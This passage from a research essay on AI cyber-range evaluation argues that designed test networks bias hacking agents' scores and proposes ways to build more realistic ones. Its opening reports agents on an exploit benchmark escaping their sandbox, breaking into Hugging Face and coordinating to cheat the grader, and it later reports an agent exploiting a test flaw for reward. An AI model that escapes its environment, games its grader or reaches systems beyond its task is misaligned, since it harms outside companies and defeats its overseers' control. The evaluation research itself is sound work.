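An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence from a working network. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

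The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Hugging Face believes they wanted the benchmark's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But METR, an evaluation organisation that examined the agents' logs at OpenAI, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

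Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own models, so the evidence that the intrusion happened doesn't depend on OpenAI's account. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

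Nobody had planted a route through Hugging Face's systems, and people and software were defending them. The intrusion therefore shows that agents can succeed on a working network, which AISI's Zero Energy could not show because it was a range. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed to solve Zero Energy, also took part. Sol's agents repeated an exploit and copied some private test data. So a model that fails on a range when working alone may still do damage when other agents share their discoveries with it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the stronger Astra model was not involved.

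The published accounts of the intrusion don't give enough information to calculate a success rate, because OpenAI mentions other, unsuccessful attempts without saying how many. The companies describe successful attacks on three targets: OpenAI's own research systems, a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting, and Hugging Face. The success rate would be 1% if the agents attacked 300 targets in total, but much higher if they attacked only a few besides these three.

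Other figures from the incident can't replace that count. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, but they were steps in an intrusion that succeeded. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Because the 700 shared what they found, they are closer to one attempt with a very large budget than to 700 separate attempts. An attempt with that budget can succeed despite many dead ends, and few companies' networks have faced an attack on that scale.

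Hugging Face is also an unusual target because it processes files that strangers upload. It says the intrusion began where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A company like Marlow has no such upload service, though it may have weaknesses that Hugging Face does not.

The incident also doesn't show that training on designed tasks gave the agents their skill. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model with a copy that had not received those rewards.

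### Habits that suit a built network

Training on designed tasks could also give an agent false expectations about working networks. A researcher could look for them by training one of two copies of a model on designed tasks and running both copies on the same networks. None of the studies above made that comparison, so the evidence about particular expectations is indirect.

An agent might learn to expect a single solution. For Cyber-Zero, a language model filtered out attempts that didn't match the write-up, so the training examples probably exclude other valid solutions. Reinforcement learning can teach the opposite, because a simple checker gives the same reward for any route. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate software it wasn't supposed to see. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. This was cheating, but intruders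 also look for ways in that nobody planned. To test for this habit, a researcher could build a network with two routes, close one after the agent has started along it, and record how long each copy of the agent takes to switch.

It is harder to detect whether a model treats every oddity as a clue. Zhuo and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on incidental details by moving files, changing network settings and adding irrelevant code in the CTF-Dojo challenges. With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges when these details varied and 169 when they stayed the same. The researchers conclude that variety prevents overfitting, but the model wasn't learning between attempts. They also mention a more likely explanation, that some containers had faulty settings which a change sometimes corrected. A better test would add useless files that look as odd as the useful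 one, then compare how much of its budget each copy of the model uses on them.

There is more evidence about persistence. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym, although no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR likewise found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

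It is less clear that solvable training tasks caused this persistence. If an agent gets no reward for giving up and sometimes gets one for carrying on, any kind of task can teach it to carry on. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were also impossible by accident, such as a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. A researcher could measure persistence by mixing solvable and unsolvable networks and recording when each copy of the agent gives up. Persistence can be useful on a working network, though. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, and agents that gave up easily would probably not have got in.

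Finally, an agent might learn to stop at the first flag. Attempts in CTF-Dojo end when the agent captures one, so the training examples don't show what to do afterwards. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the correct flag, in many cases for days, and carried on. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they seem to have been trying to satisfy a grader, not just to find a flag. To test whether training makes an agent stop too early, a researcher could ask for the current customer records on Marlow's network, leave an outdated set on the file server, and see which copy of the model stops when it finds that set.

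## Building test networks with less design in them

Since testers can rarely use working networks, those who want scores that carry over to them have to change the test networks instead.

### Adding clutter

The easiest change is to keep the planted route and add other services and files around it. Mai and colleagues criticise older practice platforms for exposing only the vulnerable service, and they add harmless services as noise. A builder could add a staff wiki, a time-sheet server and a few years of old files to the Marlow Instruments network. The agent then has to search for the route, so its measured success is less overstated.

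Real flaws that lead nowhere would slow the agent more than harmless systems would, but the builder has to decide how many to add and how tempting to make them. Those choices largely determine the score, and red-team reports don't record enough failed leads to show how many would be normal. Adding these flaws also leaves the network with a single route, so if the network already understates ability for that reason, they make the understatement worse.

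### Copying real routes and real networks

A builder can also make a range from attack routes that worked in real intrusions, as SpecterOps does for AI testing. But every such range still contains a route, and the builder needs access to confidential client work.

LudusHound, a tool from SpecterOps, can copy a real network's Active Directory setup onto virtual machines in a couple of hours. It takes data from BloodHound, a program that maps permissions in Active Directory, and rebuilds the users, groups, permissions, log-in sessions and links between domains. The copy keeps the real network's nested groups and excess permissions, along with attack routes and dead ends that nobody planned.

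However, LudusHound copies only the directory. When it was released in July 2025, it did not support Microsoft's certificate service or Microsoft's software for managing company computers. A copy of Marlow's working network would preserve the backup account's power over the domain controller, but not the spreadsheet of log-ins. A copy of the network of either organisation that CISA's red team attacked in 2026 would lack the route the team used to take over the domain.

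Copying a real company's network also raises a privacy problem. Removing names and documents protects employees, but an intruder could still learn from the remaining permissions how to attack the company. Most such copies would have to stay private, so other researchers couldn't check results obtained on them.

When a network is too large to copy, LudusHound can rebuild a single attack path and leave out everything else. The resulting test network is based on a real company's but has the same layout as a designed attack chain.

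### Generating networks from rules

Skandylas and Asplund's software generates network layouts that satisfy a set of constraints, such as which systems must appear together and which may exchange traffic. With 12 subsystems, each a small group of machines, it can produce more than 11.5 million networks.

The generator then divides the network with locks, which are barriers that need a credential or some other key. It picks a starting area, puts the key to the first lock somewhere the attacker can already reach, opens that lock, and repeats with the enlarged area. The attacker can therefore reach every key without first opening the lock it fits. On real virtual machines, the route also depends on each exploit working without crashing anything.

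This variety makes it harder for agents to benefit from one builder's habits, and an average over many networks is more informative than a score on one. But each network is still guaranteed to have an attack route. The networks in the experiments also use only three types of subsystem, with six vulnerabilities each, so they differ more in arrangement than in content.

Ghanem's objection that automatic generators lose the coherent story of a real network applies here too. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) partly answers it. In this system, a language model proposes an exercise, and ordinary software accepts only the parts it can match to working components. Those components can produce support tickets, chat exports, operations notes and backups. The system records what each step needs from earlier ones, so a file on one machine can supply the credential for another.

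Acosta and colleagues built 226 scenarios with 867 steps. In 410 of those steps, they used generated material such as files and credentials rather than a catalogued software vulnerability. But each step has a known solution, and the generated documents exist to support the steps. The scenarios therefore include the informative documents that Ghanem misses, but not the thousands of irrelevant ones that would surround them at a company.

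### Seeding flaws at random

Another way to avoid planting a route is to scatter permissions and flaws at random, then search for routes. Kali Linux Tutorials' *BadBlood* describes a tool that fills a test Active Directory with thousands of objects and gives it different users, groups and permissions on every run.

Random seeding removes the company's structure along with the builder's intention. The comparison with a university's directory showed that older random generators produce networks with routes spread too evenly and no strong bottlenecks. An agent could do well on such a network because there are many separate routes through it, then get stuck at a bottleneck in a real one.

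ADSynth, the generator that Nguyen and colleagues compared with the university's network, first sets up departments, offices and tiers of privilege, then breaks the rules of that structure at a rate the user chooses. For example, it logs a privileged user in to a less protected machine, where an intruder could steal their credentials. It can generate a graph of 100,000 points in about 21 seconds.

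The result resembles the university's network in its bottlenecks and in the share of users with a route to the top accounts, but it is less accurate about log-ins. Most people at the university use one or two computers, whereas many of ADSynth's users are logged in to far more. ADSynth also produces only a graph, so someone still has to build the machines before an agent can attack them.

### Simulating the history

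ADSynth's mistakes have no causes. In a working network, a permission exists because somebody once needed it. Forward construction would simulate those needs and let the weaknesses follow. None of the generators above does this in full. For Marlow, it could work like this:

1. The builder starts with a sound network of six machines, in which employees have only the access they need.
2. A program simulates eight years of hiring, departures, client projects, upgrades and emergencies. Each event creates a need, such as a client who has to upload drawings.
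3. A simulated administrator meets the need. The administrator might create an account that expires, or might open the guest log-in to the internet because it is quicker.
4. When the need ends, the administrator sometimes removes the access and sometimes forgets. Occasional audits catch part of what remains.
5. The program computes the attack graph. It lists everything an intruder can reach at the start, adds whatever that access makes possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. A route exists if the list includes the customer records.
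6. The builder keeps the network whether or not it has a route, and records the answer.

If administrators grant one temporary permission a month and remove 70% of them on time, about 29 of the 96 permissions will remain after eight years. Many will be useless to an intruder, but some may connect, as the guest log-in and the spreadsheet do.

Keeping every network avoids RangeFactory's selection effect. If 60 of 100 simulated networks have a route and an agent breaks into 45, it succeeds on 75% of the networks with a route and 45% of all networks. The 75% figure measures how well the agent finds routes that exist, and the 45% figure estimates how often companies like the simulated ones would lose their records. A tester who discarded the 40 networks without a route could report only the 75% figure.

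A simulated history could also supply the missing documents. The client's project, for example, would leave a request for access, a few emails and perhaps a reminder to close the guest log-in. A language model could write all the documents from the same list of events, so they would agree with each other. Most would be about people and machines unrelated to the customer records.

The main drawback is that the builder still influences the network, by choosing the assumptions instead of the route. If the simulated administrators remove 90% of permissions instead of 70%, about 10 remain instead of 29. The builder should base these rates on companies' own change records, then compare the resulting networks with real ones on bottlenecks, log-ins per user and the share of users with a route. Real networks vary so much that the builder needs several sets of rates. The builder should also set the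 rates before any agent attacks, so that nobody can adjust them to get a preferred score.

This work needs people who know how networks decay. Ghanem says people with the skills to build realistic ranges are mostly busy defending real systems. Forward construction would need them to write and check the rules, but not to design every network by hand.

### Finding the routes afterwards

A computed attack graph includes only the weaknesses that the simulation recorded. The finished machines may have others, like the router mistake in Zero Energy, so the builder also needs to search the real network for them.

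Tung and colleagues developed AEGIS to find attack routes for military exercises, and it shows one way to build a test network with less design in it. It has full access to every machine, so it can find out what is there without breaking in. It lists the installed software and tests the connections between all the machines. It then looks for published exploits and proposes up to five misconfigurations per machine.

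AEGIS confirms that an individual attack worked by checking whether a particular file has appeared on the target, instead of relying on the language model's output. When it combines attacks into a route, it tries another option if one fails. Each action takes 10 to 20 minutes, too long to test every combination, so the search favours exploits that seemed reliable on their own.

On a 46-machine exercise network, AEGIS found working attack routes, including one to the domain controller. It also found open ports, default passwords and permissive firewall rules that the organisers hadn't intended. Tung and colleagues say the system cut scenario development from months to days.

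AEGIS's failure to find a route would be much weaker evidence, because it relies largely on published software flaws. One of the human-written attacks in the same exercise used none and still compromised 28 machines, mainly by exploiting how Active Directory works. AEGIS can't find many attacks of that kind, so it may find no route through a network that an expert could easily compromise.

Builders should therefore combine such a search with permission maps and human review, and use the results only to label networks. Discarding every network that AEGIS couldn't beat would bring back the selection effect that forward construction avoids.

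### Networks with no known route

The networks without a route can also show whether an agent knows when to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in software engineering. In *Knowing When to Stop*, they took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Some obstacles cleared if the agent tried again, so giving up at the first error was also a mistake.

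When only outside help could solve the problem, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but they still used up their whole budget in 33.5%. A tool for asking a person for help reduced that kind of failure from 34.0% to 6.7%. Designers of hacking tests should likewise let the agent finish by reporting that it found no route, and should tell it in advance that some networks may not have one. Otherwise, the results may reflect the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

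*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to score whether an agent declines tasks when it should. It pairs each task that an agent should complete with a nearly identical one that it should decline, and gives credit only for getting both right. An agent that always continues or always refuses therefore scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. Models' ability to decline was largely independent of their ability to complete tasks, so an ordinary cyber range score may be a poor measure of it.

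For Marlow, the tester could pair the working network with a copy that lacks the spreadsheet. Deleting the spreadsheet closes all four known routes and changes almost nothing else.

But it is hard to be sure that a network has no attack route. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes tasks that researchers tried to make impossible by removing essential tools. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. Networks offer more ways around an obstacle than these tasks do, so testers should label such a network "no known route". If an agent finds a route, the tester should credit the success and correct the label.

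An agent can also never be certain that a network is secure, though it can easily tell when a folder is locked. A tester could instead ask the agent at intervals how likely it is to succeed. Across many networks, an agent with good judgement should succeed about one time in five when it gives a 20% chance.

One security test has already included items with nothing to find. In *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an agent compared old and new versions of software to identify the security flaw that an update had fixed. It located the flaw in 10 of 20 real cases and correctly gave no diagnosis in all five cases without a flaw. The latter result is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that was right on only 55% of such cases would get all five right about once in twenty tries.

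Unsolvable networks are expensive to run, since an agent that won't stop uses its full budget every time. They also need strict isolation, given what agents with impossible tasks did in the Hugging Face incident.

### An experiment to isolate the bias

Researchers could measure the bias directly by building several versions of the same network that differ in how the weaknesses arose. Two partial precedents vary other things. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders, and Jiang and colleagues place each attack chain in four different networks.

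| Version | Weaknesses | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| One route | One planted chain | Little |
| Several routes | As many planted chains as the accumulated version has routes, with similar lengths and shared steps | Little |
| Accumulated | The result of a simulated history, with at least one known route | A lot |
| No route | The result of another simulated history, with no known route | A lot |

Every version should have the same machines, monitoring and starting point. The routes should also use similar techniques, so that an agent doesn't fail on one version because that version requires a skill the others don't. The researchers would get the last two versions by running many simulated histories and choosing one of each kind at random. They should report what share of the histories produced a route, since success on the accumulated version applies only to histories that did.

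Let *S*₁, *S*ₘ and *S*ₐ be an agent's success rates with one route, several routes and accumulated weaknesses. The bias is

*S*₁ − *S*ₐ = (*S*₁ − *S*ₘ) + (*S*ₘ − *S*ₐ).

The first difference on the right is the effect of having only one route, and the second is the effect of the clutter and the missing clues. If the success rates were 43%, 70% and 50%, the range would understate ability by only 7 percentage points, because two larger biases, of 27 and 20 points, would partly cancel.

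Researchers should give agents the same budget on every version and record success at several points as the agents use it, because a larger budget could reverse the bias. They should also test an older and a newer model to see whether the bias is changing.

The experiment also needs many networks. With 20 base networks, four versions of each and ten runs per version, one model would make 800 runs. These would cost about $134,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The margin of error on a 43% success rate would be about 7 percentage points if the network made no difference to the outcome, and about 22 if every run on the same network ended the same way. Adding networks would therefore usually reduce the margin of error more than repeating runs.

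People should attack some of the networks too. AISI already has people attempt its custom challenges for comparison, according to Ghanem. Each person should see only one version of a network, because they would remember what they learned from it when attacking another. If three people attacked each version of five base networks, they would make 60 attempts. At 20 hours each, which is AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, the comparison would need 1,200 hours of skilled work.

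| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Agents do worst on the accumulated version | Designed ranges overstate their ability on neglected networks |
| Agents do better with several routes and with accumulated weaknesses than with one route | A single route hides ability, so designed ranges understate it |
| Agents do about equally well on all three | Neither the number of routes nor the clutter matters much |
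| Agents do about as well with one route as with accumulated weaknesses, but better with several routes | Having a single route lowers success about as much as the clutter and missing clues do, so the two biases cancel out |
| Agents do worse on the accumulated version but people don't | Agents are poor at searching or judging leads |
| Both do worse on the accumulated version | Neglected networks are harder for any intruder to search |
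| The newer model improves most on the accumulated version | Range scores understate the rate of progress |
| Agents reach the objective on the no-route version | The builders missed a route, and probably missed others elsewhere |

The experiment would measure bias relative to networks with simulated neglect. Researchers could test whether the simulation is close enough to real neglect by adding a few copies of real networks, even if they had to keep those copies private.

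### What a range result should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the builders made and chose the network. A published result should state:

- whether anyone planted a route, how many routes the builders know of, and how they searched for others
- how many candidate networks they discarded, and whether an AI model's failure was the reason
- how many machines and known dead ends lie off the routes
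- which defences were active, which ones the testers turned off, and whether anyone responded to alerts
- what access and information the agent had, and whether its instructions implied that a route existed
- the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and whether success was still rising at the limit
- the number of different networks and the number of runs on each, including runs that ended early
- what counted as success, and how the testers treated unplanned routes
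- how people performed under the same conditions
- how often the agent stopped correctly, or falsely reported success, on networks with no known route
- the date of the test and whether the flaws were already public, since Irregular warns that disclosure can make an unchanged challenge easier.

For example, a score of 45% on Marlow's built network might come from nine successes in 20 runs on one six-machine network. The network might have one planted route, no known dead ends and nobody watching the alarms, and the agent might have known that a route existed. A reader who has those details can see that the score is weak evidence of how often the same agent would succeed against companies that have neglected their networks for eight years.
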